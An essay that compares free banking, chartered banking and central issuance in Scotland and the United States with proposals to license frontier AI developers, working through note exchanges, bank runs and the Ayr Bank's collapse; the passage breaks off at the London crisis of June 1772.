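# What Free Banking Reveals About Decentralized and Licensed Frontier AI Development

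## Private bank notes and the question they raise for AI

Under free banking, private banks can open and issue their own paper money without a charter that an official or a legislature could refuse. Scotland had such a system for more than a century, and many American states had one before the Civil War. Governments then moved toward central issuance, in which one institution issues all or nearly all of a country's notes. Economists still disagree about whether competition among issuers or central control better prevented systemic failure. A systemic failure is a breakdown that spreads beyond the firm that caused it and harms people who never dealt with that firm.

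The same question now arises for frontier AI, the models at or near the limit of current capability. Companies are competing to build these models, and governments are deciding whether a developer should need official permission before training or releasing one. If competition among banks kept the whole banking system safe, there is some reason to hope that competition among AI developers might do the same. The case for restricting AI development is stronger if only central control kept banking safe. How much stronger depends on how similar the two industries are and on what the banks' record shows.

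Assessments of free banking's historical record differ. *Free Banking in History and Theory*, a survey of economists' work, reports a consensus among economic historians that where a country tried something close to free banking, as Scotland and Canada did, it served the typical user of money better than the more restricted systems elsewhere. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, has published a less favorable account of the United States, describing widespread counterfeiting, many bank failures and two severe panics, though New York and Massachusetts did well.

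These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "free" refers to different rules. Fessenden (2018) points out in *When Banking Was 'Free'* that in America it meant free entry. The states still regulated the banks that entered. Massachusetts, one of the successes of the "free banking era," had no free banks until 1859.

### How a note-issuing bank worked

A bank note was a particular bank's paper promise to pay the holder a stated sum in specie (gold or silver coin). Redeeming a note meant returning it to the issuer for coin at face value, or par. People used notes much as they later used checks, but a note was the bank's own debt (Dwyer 1996, *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States*) and could pass through many hands before anyone redeemed it.

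Suppose a bank lends a linen merchant £100 in its own notes. The merchant buys yarn with them, the spinner pays the rent with them, and the notes stay in circulation. Meanwhile, the merchant pays interest on the loan, while the bank pays none on the notes. Kroszner (1995) explains in *Free Banking* that the longer the public held notes before redeeming them, the less coin the bank had to keep and the more it earned. Since only some of the notes came back on an ordinary day, a bank could hold coin worth a fraction of its notes and put the rest of its funds into loans and securities. Holding more coin made the bank safer but less profitable. Rivals also influenced how much coin a bank held, because they could collect its notes and present them all for redemption at once.

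A note usually lost some of its value far from the bank that issued it. In Dwyer's example, someone in New York City with $100 in Indiana notes might get $98.50 in specie for them. The $1.50 discount covered the cost and delay of sending the notes back to Indiana, and it grew if people began to doubt the bank. Trade publications called banknote reporters printed these discounts, so readers could see how a bank's reputation affected the value of its notes.

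Dwyer also gives a simplified balance sheet for an American free bank:

| Assets | | Liabilities and capital | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds on deposit with the state | $50,000 | Notes in circulation | $50,000 |
| Loans to customers | $30,000 | Owners' capital | $50,000 |
| Capital that owners have promised but not yet paid in | $15,000 | | |
| Specie | $5,000 | | |
| Total | $100,000 | Total | $100,000 |

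This bank is solvent, with $100,000 in assets against $50,000 in notes, but it holds only $5,000 in coin. If holders of $6,000 in notes arrive on the same morning, the bank runs out of coin even though nothing has happened to its loans or bonds. It doesn't have time to turn them into coin. Under the free banking laws, a holder whom the bank had turned away could file a protest with the state banking authority. If the bank did not pay within a grace period, the authority closed it, sold its bonds and divided the proceeds among the noteholders.

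A shortage of coin can also cause a real loss. If every noteholder came at once, the bank would have to raise $45,000 from other assets with a book value of $95,000. It could still pay everyone in full if a hurried sale brought in a little over 47 cents on the dollar, and the owners would bear the loss. A bank with the same notes and coin but only $5,000 of capital would have $50,000 in other assets and would need to sell them for 90 cents on the dollar. These calculations hold only if the assets are genuine. Dwyer compares the sound bank with a fraudulent Michigan bank whose assets also total $100,000 but consist entirely of loans to its own stockholders.

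A lender of last resort is an institution that lends to solvent banks in a panic when nobody else will. The case for having one depends on the first of these banks, which has good assets but an empty vault.

### Dates

The Scottish episode runs from 1716, when the Bank of Scotland's monopoly on issuing notes ended, to the British acts of 1844 and 1845, which barred new banks from issuing notes. The American episode begins with Michigan's free banking law of 1837, a year after the federal charter of the Second Bank of the United States expired, and ends in 1863, when Congress created national banks. Eighteen of the 32 states adopted free banking, most of them in 1849 or later.

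The acts of 1844 and 1845 also began Britain's move to central issuance. In America, Congress began the move with banking acts in 1863 and 1864, followed by a 10 percent tax on state bank notes that took effect in July 1866, according to the magazine Financial History (2011). A central bank came only with the Federal Reserve Act of December 23, 1913. Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law* traces that act to the crisis of 1907, when the country had to rely on the financier J.P. Morgan to organize private credit for banks.

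### Four regimes, and their counterparts in AI

A contest between "free" and "licensed" banking would lump together systems that worked quite differently. Four regimes fit the record better.

| Regime | Who may issue notes | Banking example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry with private discipline | Anyone; rivals, customers and the owners' own exposure to loss do the policing | Scotland before 1845 | Developers need no prior permission |
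| Open entry under fixed rules | Anyone who meets conditions set out in law | American free banks | Developers must publish safety rules and report incidents |
| Entry by permission | Those whom an authority chooses to approve | Banks with charters from a legislature | Developers need approval before release |
| Single issuer | One institution | A central bank with a monopoly of notes | One state-run project |

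Scotland only roughly fits the model of open entry with private discipline. Its three largest banks held charters that limited their owners' liability, while the others entered as partnerships whose partners were personally liable for all the bank's debts. Parliament also banned notes for less than £1 in 1765. Rockoff's *Institutional Requirements for Stable Free Banking* begins from a passage in which Adam Smith called for such a ban and for a duty to redeem notes immediately and unconditionally. Given those two restraints, Smith thought, banking could "with safety to the public, be rendered in all other respects perfectly free."

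US federal AI policy leans toward this regime. The executive order of June 2026 asks frontier developers to cooperate with the government voluntarily. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights section 3(c), which bars anyone from reading the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI," a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before anyone may sell them.

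American free banking laws required a founder to raise a minimum amount of capital, deposit approved bonds with the state as security for the notes, redeem notes at par on demand, keep to a single office, and file regular reports, which the state published in newspapers. Anyone who met these requirements could open a bank, and the state had no discretion to refuse. A similar AI law would let any developer proceed if it published its safety rules and reported serious incidents. Officials could enforce these conditions but could not turn away a developer because they distrusted it.

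Rolnick and Weber (1985) explain in *Banking Instability and Regulation in the U.S. Free Banking Era* that before 1837 every new American bank needed a charter, which state legislatures granted at their discretion. The charters set reserve and capital requirements and limited the kinds of loans a bank could make, and getting one was so cumbersome and political that few banks succeeded. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the limits were harsher further west, where banking was illegal in the territories and many frontier states allowed only one or two banks.

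A bank charter differs from release approval in one respect. A legislature judged a bank once, at its founding, and the bank then issued notes as its business required, whereas an authority that approves releases judges each product. Recent proposals in Congress differ on this point. A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Ban Superintelligence Act would require laboratories to get a government permit before working on advanced AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The permit is more like a bank charter and has the same weakness, because approving a firm does not guarantee the quality of the notes or models it later issues.

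### Licensing several issuers is not central issuance

Entry by permission differs from a single issuer, though both let the state decide who may take part. The laws that ended free banking restricted entry without giving the Bank of England a monopoly on notes. The *Bank Charter Act 1844* barred new issuers throughout the United Kingdom but let those lawfully issuing notes on May 6 of that year continue. The *Bank Notes (Scotland) Act 1845* then limited each Scottish issuer to its average circulation over the preceding year plus the amount of coin it held at its head office.

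England and Scotland diverged because their rules on bank mergers differed. NatWest Group's *Banknotes bill, 1844* explains that when English banks merged, the absorbed bank's allowance lapsed. Scottish banks that merged could add their allowances together. England now has a single issuer, while three commercial banks in Scotland still issue notes.

Congress also licensed note issuers. By the end of 1864, 683 banks held federal charters, and each could issue up to $500,000 in notes against Treasury bonds, according to Federal Reserve History's *National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864*. The tax then reduced state bank notes in circulation from $143 million in 1865 to $4 million by 1867. The national banks were private firms supervised by a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency. The first Comptroller, Hugh McCulloch, preferred to convert existing state banks rather than charter new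 ones because he believed the system needed experienced managers, according to the history published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Champ's *The National Banking System* (2011) dates this arrangement from 1863 to 1913. It gave the country a largely uniform currency, but banking panics kept recurring.

A government that licensed five frontier AI developers would be in roughly this position, with approved firms competing under a common supervisor. Evidence about the Bank of England's monopoly is relevant to a single state-run AI project, but much less relevant to licensing. The American panics after 1863 are not evidence against a single issuer, because the United States did not have one at the time.

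### Closures, losses and panics

Critics and defenders of free banking have often counted different things. A bank closes when it stops business, but Rolnick and Weber say it fails only if it closes without paying its creditors in full. Fessenden cites a study of New York, Wisconsin, Indiana and Minnesota in which about half of all banks closed during the free banking era, yet many of those banks redeemed their notes at face value. Dwyer finds many of these openings and closings no more alarming than those of grocery stores.

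Losses to customers are a better test, but the loss rate depends on which notes are counted. In New York in 1842, the worst year in Dwyer's figures, people holding the notes of failed free banks lost 42 percent of face value. Averaged over all the free bank notes in the state, the loss was 4 percent. The larger figure measures how much people lost when a bank failed, and the smaller one measures the risk of holding any New York free bank's note. Both can overstate actual losses, since some people had accepted the notes for less than face value.

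In a run, holders of one bank's notes rush to redeem them and may accept another bank's notes instead, whereas in a panic the rush hits many banks at once and people want specie or notes from outside the banking system. Rolnick and Weber describe how a local shock, such as a bad harvest, can lead to a panic. The shock pushes the assets of a few banks below what they owe, and well-informed customers withdraw. Other customers see the queues but cannot tell which banks the shock has affected, so they reasonably take the runs as a warning about their own banks. Sound banks then have to sell assets in a hurry, asset prices fall, and some banks that could have paid everyone no longer can.

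People who held a failed bank's notes had accepted that bank's promise to pay, but a panic also affects customers of banks that made no mistake, which is why it comes closest to systemic failure. Similarly, an AI developer may go out of business or sell a model that fails its customers without harming anyone else, but most calls for licensing come from the worry that a model will injure people who never used it.

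The two main studies differ on whether trouble at American free banks spread in this way. Rolnick and Weber found that many free banks had problems but concluded that the problems were not contagious. Dwyer describes banking panics in Indiana in 1854, after Ohio outlawed the use of small notes from other states, and in Illinois and Wisconsin in 1861, when the approach of the Civil War drove down the price of the southern bonds that backed many notes. Counts of closures cannot settle the matter because they don't distinguish banks brought down by frightened customers from banks whose bonds had lost their value.

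## How competition could restrain issuers, and why it might not

Economists argued over whether rival banks would restrain one another long before Rolnick and Weber counted American bank failures. Vera Smith (1936), in *The Rationale of Central Banking and the Free Banking Alternative*, traces this debate through the nineteenth century. On her account, governments founded the early note monopolies to help finance the state, and the economic justification came afterwards. The advocates of central banking then won the debate, and their view became "a dogma which never again came up for discussion." Dowd (2023), in *The Experience of Free Banking*, notes that even Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, both sympathetic to free markets, accepted it in 1960. Hayek reopened the question in 1976 by suggesting that governments give up their control of money, and much research followed.

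The modern case for competition starts with something mundane, the return of notes from one bank to another.

### The drain on a bank that issues too much

A note exchange is a regular meeting at which banks hand back each other's notes and settle the difference in specie. A bank that owes more than it is owed has an adverse clearing and must pay out coin. Writers as early as Lord King in 1804 thought this would stop a bank from issuing too many notes. Selgin explains the steps in *The Theory of Free Banking* (1988).

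If a bank lends out more notes than people want to hold, the borrowers spend them, and many of the notes reach shopkeepers, who take in far more than they need for making change. Shopkeepers deposit the surplus in their own banks, because a deposit can earn interest and is handier for paying rent and suppliers. Most of these are rival banks, which earn nothing by holding the issuer's notes, so they return them and ask for coin.

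Suppose four banks each have £100,000 of notes in circulation. Every week the public deposits a fifth of each bank's notes, spread evenly over the four banks. Each bank therefore takes in £5,000 of its own notes and £15,000 of its rivals'. It exchanges its rivals' notes for £15,000 of its own, and no coin changes hands. If one bank doubles its circulation, its rivals take in £30,000 of its notes each week, while it still takes in only £15,000 of theirs. It must then hand over £15,000 of coin every week for as long as it keeps the extra notes in circulation, so a bank with £30,000 in its vault would run out in two weeks.

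The drain depends on how many banks expand together:

| Banks that double their notes | Weekly loss of coin at each of them | Weekly gain at each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | £15,000 | £5,000 |
| Two | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Three | £5,000 | £15,000 |
| All four | None | No others |

Even one cautious bank makes it harder for the other three to expand. Vera Smith observed more generally that the larger the group that refuses to expand, the harder it is for the rest to do so.

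Supporters of central banking answered that the drain would cancel itself, because a bank that lends more soon has more loans to collect, and its borrowers repay it partly in rivals' notes, which give it claims on those rivals. Vera Smith replied that borrowers spend before they repay, so the bank has to meet the drain in the meantime with the coin it has. If it doesn't have enough, the exchange of notes will deter it from lending more. She expected a smaller drain from notes than from checks, since every check goes straight to a bank for collection while some notes stay in circulation. Whether the drain was large enough to restrain banks was therefore a practical question. The behavior of banks in Scotland, New England and Canada suggested to her that it could be, because they seemed well aware that they could restrain a rival by returning its notes.

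People may return only the notes they don't want, regardless of who issued them, which would weaken the restraint on over-issue. *The Theory of Free Banking* gives an example with two banks, each with $1 million in circulation. One issues another $100,000 that nobody wishes to hold. If the public returns $100,000 of notes at random, about $52,000 will be the over-issuer's and $48,000 its rival's, so the over-issuer loses less than $5,000 in coin. With three banks of unequal size, the smallest can gain roughly $8,000 in coin by over-issuing, while the largest, which has not over-issued, loses about $14,000.

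Selgin answers that if people behaved this way, small banks would grow at the expense of large ones and note issue would be spread among many tiny firms. This did not happen in Scotland, Canada or Sweden, where large and small issuers coexisted. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because it relies on the shape of the industry and not on any record of which notes people paid in.

### When every bank expands at once

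The bottom row of the table shows the mechanism's main weakness. If all four banks double their notes, each presents £30,000 a week and gets back £30,000, so none loses coin at the exchange. John Maynard Keynes said of bankers in this position that "if all move forward together no one is weakened on balance." Lawrence White, a leading defender of free banking, has granted that banks expanding by a common factor will not face adverse clearings among themselves.

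Selgin replies that payments between banks never balance exactly, so each bank keeps some coin for weeks when it owes more than it is owed. When all the banks expand, more money passes through the exchange and the random swings in what each bank owes get bigger, but the stock of coin stays the same.

Suppose each bank's weekly balance in the four-bank example is zero on average with a standard deviation of £3,000, and each bank keeps £6,000 of coin to meet it. If the balances follow a normal distribution, a bank will run short about one week in 44. If all four banks then double their notes, and twice as many independent payments pass through the exchange, the standard deviation rises by a factor of the square root of two, to about £4,240, and each bank runs short about one week in 13. If the payments double in size instead of in number, the standard deviation rises to £6,000 and each bank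 runs short about one week in six. To restore its old margin of safety, each bank needs more coin. The banks as a group can't get more, so they have to cut back their notes.

This restraint is weaker than the steady loss of reserves that a bank suffers when it over-issues alone, because it depends on how much risk bankers will tolerate. Selgin's *Bank Self-Regulation* (1995) defends it as an application of the standard theory of why banks hold reserves. Bagus and Howden object that banks can get around it by borrowing from one another to cover temporary shortfalls, or by settling less often so that more of the swings in their clearing balances cancel out. Both are also ordinary ways to keep a payment system running smoothly, so they are hard to rule out.

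Selgin thinks banks would not want to expand together, since over-lending by some lowers the interest rate on new loans and makes further lending less attractive to the others. Vera Smith reports a more pessimistic argument that a cautious banker may foresee the slump and still join the boom, because the slump will hurt every bank but only those that joined will have had the profits. She doubted that the profits would outweigh the losses if no central bank stood ready to help and any bank that stopped paying coin faced liquidation.

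Foreign trade provides one further check. When banks expand their note issue together, prices rise, imports increase, and gold leaves the country to pay for them. Critics of free banking thought this outflow came too late, after the boom had already created the conditions for a crisis.

There is little historical evidence that the exchange restrained whole banking systems, as opposed to single banks. Selgin accepted in 1995 that perhaps no statistical study of the Scottish clearings was detailed enough to confirm or refute the theory, though he considered the theory part of the best available explanation for Scotland's stability. Duncan and Nolan add in *Adam Smith and the Bankers* (2023) that the Edinburgh note exchange had no clear rules on over-issue.

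### Reputation, discounts and the owners' wealth

The exchange restrains the quantity of notes but does little about the quality of loans, because a bank that lends a modest amount to borrowers who cannot repay will not face adverse clearing until the losses become known. Free banking relies on other restraints to discourage bad loans.

Reputation is one possible restraint on issuers. People hold a bank's notes longer if it has a reputation for safety, and its rivals gain from damaging that reputation. Kroszner describes Scottish banks attacking each other's innovations in newspaper advertisements, and he thinks this gave the public much of the information it needed.

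The discount on a doubtful bank's notes also restrains the bank, by warning the next holder and making the notes harder to issue. But this restraint fades where free banking works best. White (1989) argues in *What Kinds of Monetary Institutions Would a Free Market Deliver?* that where banks may open branches freely, competition leads them all to accept one another's notes at par. Holders then see no difference in price between a good bank's notes and a bad one's, and must rely on other banks to judge which issuers are sound.

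Vera Smith gives the strongest reason to worry about noteholders. Notes pass to people who never dealt with the issuer, and when a bank fails, many of its notes will be held by people who know too little to tell good notes from bad, or who depend too much on an employer or customer to refuse them. She did not think economics could decide whether a government should therefore spread the loss over everyone. The free bankers said spreading the loss would increase the total loss.

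Unlimited liability also gives partners a strong reason to avoid failure, because everything they own is at stake. But as Duncan and Nolan discuss, partners who have already lost much of their wealth have less to lose from a gamble, so the restraint weakens as a bank gets into trouble. Small partnerships are the most exposed. In the 1820s, English note-issuing banks had three partners on average, while similar Scottish banks had more than 43.

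### How a run can begin at a sound bank

Friedman thought that fractional reserve banking, in which a bank holds coin for only part of what it owes, was inherently unstable. For example, suppose the banks hold £10 of coin for every £100 of notes, and the public redeems £5 of notes because people want to hold a little more coin. The banks now have £5 of coin against £95 of notes. To get back to their old ratio, they must shrink their notes to £50 by calling in loans or refusing new ones, even though no borrower has defaulted.

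Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, went further and showed how a run can be rational even at a sound bank. To illustrate their model with made-up numbers, suppose a hundred people each deposit £1. The bank puts the £100 into projects that pay back £1.50 for each pound after two years, but only the original pound if the bank stops them after one. Everyone knows that 25 depositors will need their money after a year, but nobody yet knows which 25. The bank promises £1.20 to anyone who withdraws after one year and divides whatever is left among those who wait.

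If only the 25 withdraw, the bank pays out £30 and leaves £70 in the projects. The £70 grows to £105, and each of the 75 who waited gets £1.40. Nobody has a reason to behave differently. The bank has also helped the people who needed money early, who got more than the £1 they would have had by investing alone.

Suppose a depositor who could wait expects all the others to withdraw. The bank owes £120 and can raise only £100, so it will pay 83 people in full, the next in line will get the last 40 pence, and the rest will get nothing. Anyone who waits will lose everything, so it makes sense to join the queue, even for someone who knows that the projects are sound. With these numbers, running makes sense for any depositor who expects more than half of the others to run. Diamond and Dybvig say that almost anything might set off such a change in expectations. The run does real damage because the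 bank has to stop productive projects halfway.

The model is about deposits, but bank notes were also payable on demand, in order of arrival.

Diamond and Dybvig compare two remedies for bank runs. A bank can announce that it will stop paying after the 25th withdrawal. Depositors who can wait then know that their money is safe, and the run never starts. This remedy fails if the number of people with an urgent need is unpredictable, since the bank may refuse to pay some of them. Government deposit insurance does better in that case, and the power to tax makes the government a natural insurer. According to the Cato Institute, the number of countries with national deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after the article came out, and the article almost certainly contributed to the increase.

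Defenders of free banking have several replies. White attributes runs to the fear that a bank is insolvent, a fear that is often justified. He also points out, as does Dowd (1988) in *Option clauses and the stability of a laisser faire monetary system*, that banks can include an option clause in their notes, which lets them postpone redemption for a fixed period in return for interest. This is close to Diamond and Dybvig's first remedy, except that the holder agrees to the delay beforehand and is paid for it.

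Another reply is that the model's bank belongs to its depositors and has no outside owners. If shareholders had put in a further £20, the bank could have paid all hundred depositors £1.20 immediately, and nobody would have had any reason to hurry. A real bank would need more capital than that, since real loans fetch less in a hurried sale. Still, the model leaves out the owners' exposure to loss, on which the case for free banking partly depends.

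The insurer doesn't have to be the state. *Bank Runs and Privately Funded Solutions* (Turdaliev and Zhang, 2024) extends the model to compare insurance that banks fund themselves with contracts designed to prevent runs. The contracts do better when runs are likely, and insurance does better otherwise.

The model proves that a sound bank can suffer a run, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. If most runs begin with well-founded doubts, they remove bad banks and the threat of one disciplines bankers, but if most begin with rumor, they destroy good banks. Bank records are needed to determine which is the case.

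### The case for an overseer that does not compete

Goodhart (1987), in *Why Do Banks Need a Central Bank?*, shifts the argument from money to bank lending. He argues that people could make payments through investment funds whose units fall in value with their assets, so nobody would gain by withdrawing first. Banks, by contrast, make loans that outsiders cannot easily value and finance them with promises to repay a fixed sum. Doubt about the loans therefore gives depositors a reason to withdraw early.

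He also considers the harm to borrowers. When a bank fails, the people who owe it money may have to repay at once, and a new lender who knows nothing of their business will offer worse terms or refuse to lend. Runs tend to come when many borrowers are already in difficulty, which makes a new lender harder to find. Borrowers are harmed even if depositors only move their money from weak banks to strong ones without asking for cash.

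These losses fall on people who had no part in the bank's mistakes. Friedman similarly argued that one issuer's failure can trigger others and so injure people who never dealt with it. Vera Smith adds that innocent banks are harmed too. She suggests treating this damage as a cost that the guilty banks impose without compensation, which is a standard economic argument for intervention.

Goodhart agrees that other banks have some reason to rescue a bank in trouble, but he thinks they will do it poorly. They must act at short notice and with little information, their own profits are at stake, and they may well ask "why help a competitor that got into trouble through its own fault?" He had concluded in an earlier book, *The Evolution of Central Banks*, that a central bank's crucial feature is that it does not compete with the banks it supervises.

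Bordo and Schwartz (2002), in *Charles Goodhart's Contributions to the History of Monetary Institutions*, dispute much of this. They argue that banks can make themselves safe with enough capital and reserves, and that the instability comes from bad monetary policy and regulation. In their view, trouble seldom spreads from one bank to the rest outside a severe panic. Many American borrowers have several lenders, and banks that receive the fleeing deposits will want to lend them. Canadian banks also ran their own club without a central bank before 1935. Even so, Bordo and Schwartz find Goodhart more persuasive than the free bankers, who they say rely on "selective elements of past financial history."

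The case against a central bank rests partly on its lack of competitors to restrain it. A sole issuer never loses coin at a note exchange, because no rival sends its notes back. Other banks hold its notes as reserves and lend more against them. *The Theory of Free Banking* illustrates this with Australia, which had several note-issuing banks and fairly stable prices before 1910. The government then began to issue its own notes and taxed private notes out of existence. By September 1914 the banks were settling with each other in the government's notes instead of specie. The government printed more to pay for the war, and prices rose sharply. The war and a ban on gold exports account for some of the increase, so the episode is better evidence of what a monopoly issuer can do than of what it usually does.

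Vera Smith's figures also show private banks keeping steadier reserves than a central bank. Between November 1925 and March 1935, the London clearing banks kept their cash between 10 and 12 percent of deposits, while the Bank of England's reserve proportion ranged from 11.5 to 65.5 percent. A central bank might let its reserve vary to cushion other banks, but Smith considered changes in central bank money the main source of large fluctuations in credit. She also pointed out that governments usually excused a central bank that could not pay, a protection private banks did not have.

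A lender of last resort has a similar drawback. Banks that count on a rescue will lend more freely than they otherwise would, and the free bankers argued that without rescues the crises would stop. Vera Smith, who was sympathetic to free banking, thought this argument was incomplete. If reckless banks can cause careful ones to fail, refusing to lend punishes both. She wrote that the argument for a lender of last resort remained "very powerful" unless free banking could be shown to eliminate general runs and the trade cycle.

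### Five conditions

The arguments on both sides suggest that competition can prevent systemic failure when five conditions hold. The list combines those arguments, and none of the economists above presents it in this form. None of the conditions is specific to money, so one can ask whether they hold in other industries, including frontier AI.

1. Bad conduct shows quickly. Over-issue appears at the next note exchange, within days or weeks. A portfolio of bad loans can stay hidden for years, and competition restrains it much less well.

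2. Customers can withdraw at once. Rivals and noteholders can punish a bank only because it must redeem its notes on demand. The same right makes runs possible, so it does most good where people can tell a bad bank from a sound one.

3. The firm at fault bears the loss. Adverse clearings and unlimited liability both put the cost on the bank that caused it. The restraint weakens if the owners have little left to lose, if they expect a rescue, or if the damage falls on borrowers and rival banks.

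4. Losses are limited and recoverable. A noteholder can lose no more than the face value of the note, and somebody can make that good in money later. It is much harder to restore a business that had to close because its bank called in a loan.

5. Firms do not share one hidden weakness. A cautious bank drains coin from a reckless one, but four banks making the same mistake do nothing to correct each other. Nor can they easily rescue each other if they all hold the same bad asset, as many banks in Illinois and Wisconsin held southern bonds in 1861.

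## What happened in Scotland, 1716 to 1845

The Scottish parliament chartered the Bank of Scotland in 1695 and gave it a banking monopoly that expired in 1716. No sizable rival appeared until 1727, when the Royal Bank of Scotland obtained a charter. The fight between the two banks produced several of the institutions for which Scottish free banking is now known.

### Note duels and the option clause

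The Royal Bank collected Bank of Scotland notes and redeemed them all at once, a tactic historians call a note duel. Kroszner describes the "note pickers" banks hired to do this, some of whom paid the public a little extra for a rival's notes. He thinks the threat of a raid was useful because it kept reserves up. But a raid tested only a bank's stock of coin, so a bank with good loans could still run out. The Bank of Scotland stopped paying coin for eight months in 1728, then recovered and outlasted the free banking period.

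*The Option Clause in Free-Banking Theory and History* (Shah 1997) describes what followed. The Bank of Scotland had stopped payment twice before, in 1704 and 1715, and had paid noteholders 5 percent a year for the delay. This time allies of the Royal Bank sued. The court upheld the noteholder's right to "summary diligence," a procedure in Scots law that lets a creditor enforce a debt without first suing. In 1730 the bank responded by writing its old practice into its notes as an option clause. Under the 1750 wording, the holder of a one-pound note would get a pound on demand or, if the directors chose, a pound and sixpence after six months. Sixpence was a fortieth of a pound, so the holder earned 5 percent a year for the wait, the most the usury laws allowed.

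That legal ceiling limited what the clause could do in a run. Rockoff (2009), in *Upon Daedalian Wings of Paper Money*, mentions 4 percent as the yield on long-term bonds in this economy. A holder who waited six months for payment therefore gained about half a percent over the market return. Shah points out that this bonus has to outweigh the risk that the bank will never pay. On these figures, it does so only if the holder thinks the chance of losing everything is below about one in 200.

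The Royal Bank advertised against the clause, but the public kept accepting the notes. Kroszner takes this to mean that people found a small risk of delay reasonable in return for interest and a safer bank. Shah doubts this because customers did not switch from the Royal Bank's notes to the Bank of Scotland's, as they should have if the clause had made the notes better. He thinks people trusted the Bank of Scotland and ignored the wording.

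No other bank adopted the clause until 1752, and nobody invoked it until 1756. When the Edinburgh banks attacked their new Glasgow rivals in the 1750s, the Glasgow banks survived by other means. Scottish banks discouraged redemption by checking each note and coin, counting slowly, giving tellers long breaks, and questioning the patriotism of anyone who wanted gold. Banks did invoke the clause during the Seven Years' War (1756 to 1763), when coin was leaving for London, but they made speculators and the agents of rival banks wait while still paying ordinary customers in coin. Shah finds no case after 1730 in which a bank used the clause to suspend payment on all its notes at once, the use modern advocates have in mind.

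### The Act of 1765

Merchants could legally issue notes too, and in the early 1760s many did. Some notes were for a shilling (a twentieth of a pound) or less. A parody note printed in Glasgow offered the bearer one penny or, at the directors' option, three ballads six days later. Rockoff suspects that the main cause of the small notes was a shortage of small coins. The Seven Years' War had pushed up the price of silver, which made shillings worth more abroad than at home. He dates the peak of the banks' small notes to 1763 and 1764, using a collectors' catalogue of Scottish notes.

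Adam Smith called the new issuers "beggarly bankers." Shah reports that they invoked option clauses recklessly, even when customers made routine requests for coin, and that the public came to want the clauses abolished.

Bankers also wanted the clause abolished. By early 1763 the Bank of Scotland and the Royal Bank had told the government that they would give it up in return for the sole right to issue notes. The Glasgow banks campaigned against the clause because they feared that in a crisis the Edinburgh banks would invoke it and leave them short of coin. Established local banks also wanted to get rid of the merchants' notes. The Privy Council, the king's advisers, rejected the monopoly but recommended banning the clause and all notes below £5. Parliament set the minimum at £1 instead, and the Act took effect in May 1766.

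The Act protected existing banks even though they had no monopoly. New banks could no longer delay payment or issue notes for a few shillings, so they needed more coin to open. Kroszner argues that this raised the minimum practical size of a bank.

### The weekly exchange

Competition among the banks also produced a system for returning notes. The two Edinburgh banks had agreed to accept each other's notes in 1751 but still refused those of the provincial banks. In November 1769 a new provincial bank, the Ayr Bank, offered to take all reputable notes at par if other banks would do the same. Most provincial banks agreed, and in May 1771 the Edinburgh banks joined them under pressure from their customers. The banks exchanged notes every week in Edinburgh and could settle in securities or claims on London as well as in specie.

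Duncan and Nolan report that the Aberdeen Banking Company stayed out of the note exchange and urged other banks to decline its notes, because it expected the notes to circulate longer if nobody sent them back. Bankers evidently felt the restraint that the theory of adverse clearing predicts. The large banks later tried to force outsiders to join.

As the exchange became established, confidence in notes grew and reserves shrank. Kroszner writes that after the option clause disappeared, banks typically held specie, or funds they could quickly turn into specie in London, equal to about 50 percent of their demand liabilities, and that this later fell to 2 or 3 percent. He counts the low figure as a success because the banks ran safely on so little. Duncan and Nolan think it left the system little room to absorb a shock.

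### The rise of the Ayr Bank

A group of landowners and other wealthy Scots founded the Ayr Bank, formally Douglas, Heron and Company, in 1769 to relieve borrowers who had been complaining that the Edinburgh banks lent too little. By 1772 it accounted for a quarter of Scottish banks' notes and deposits and 40 percent of their assets. The Bank of Scotland and the Royal Bank together held 21 percent of the assets.

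The Ayr Bank lent for long-term investments, although its notes were payable on demand. It also lent heavily to its own shareholders, so part of its capital existed only on paper. In 1776 a committee appointed by the owners found that all three branches had lent without proper authority. The Edinburgh managers had once written to Ayr to complain about lax standards there. Rockoff warns that the owners wanted someone to sue, but he finds the number of abuses in the report hard to dismiss.

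According to a history of Scottish banking reproduced by Electric Scotland, the bank sent paid agents around the country to gather coin and other banks' notes, which forced more of its own notes into circulation. Its notes soon came back for redemption. To redeem them, the bank borrowed in London by drawing bills of exchange, which are orders to an agent to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date. It sold the bills for cash and drew new ones to pay them off when they fell due.

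This was an expensive way to borrow. Suppose the bank owed £100,000 in London on three-month bills, the buyers of each new set of bills deducted interest at 5 percent a year, and the London agent charged half a percent commission every time. The debt would grow to about £107,300 in a year. The usury laws capped the interest the bank could charge its own borrowers at 5 percent, so it would lose money on every loan it financed this way, even if every borrower repaid.

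### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Several things helped the Ayr Bank last almost three years, even though the note exchange should have exposed it within weeks. The two Edinburgh banks did not join the exchange until 1771, and the exchange did not operate regularly until about 1774, after the bank had closed. Members could also settle with claims on London, so an adverse clearing added to the bank's London debt before it emptied the vault. Kroszner adds that the bank delayed settlements by saying funds were on the way from London.

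The bank's lenders and owners did no better. When its London correspondents refused further credit, the bank sent representatives to London, who arranged more. The managers told shareholders that business was flourishing and declared a dividend in May 1771.

The Ayr Bank's rivals had something to gain from its growth. Smith thought the older banks had used its arrival to get out of their own overextended lending, as their weaker borrowers moved to it. By the end of 1771 the Edinburgh banks distrusted its notes. They had also been cutting back their own lending, which sent it still more borrowers. The note exchange gave competitors a reason to return a reckless bank's notes, but they had less reason to stop it from taking on bad customers.

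### June 1772

On June 10 a London bank, Neale, James, Fordyce and Down, went bankrupt. One partner, Alexander Fordyce, had fled to France after losing £300,000 betting that East India Company shares would fall. His bank was the largest buyer of Scottish bills in London, so Scottish banks could no longer count on replacing old bills with new ones. The Cato Institute's *Legislating Instability*, economic historian Tyler Goodspeed's summary of his book on the crisis, describes the events almost day by day.

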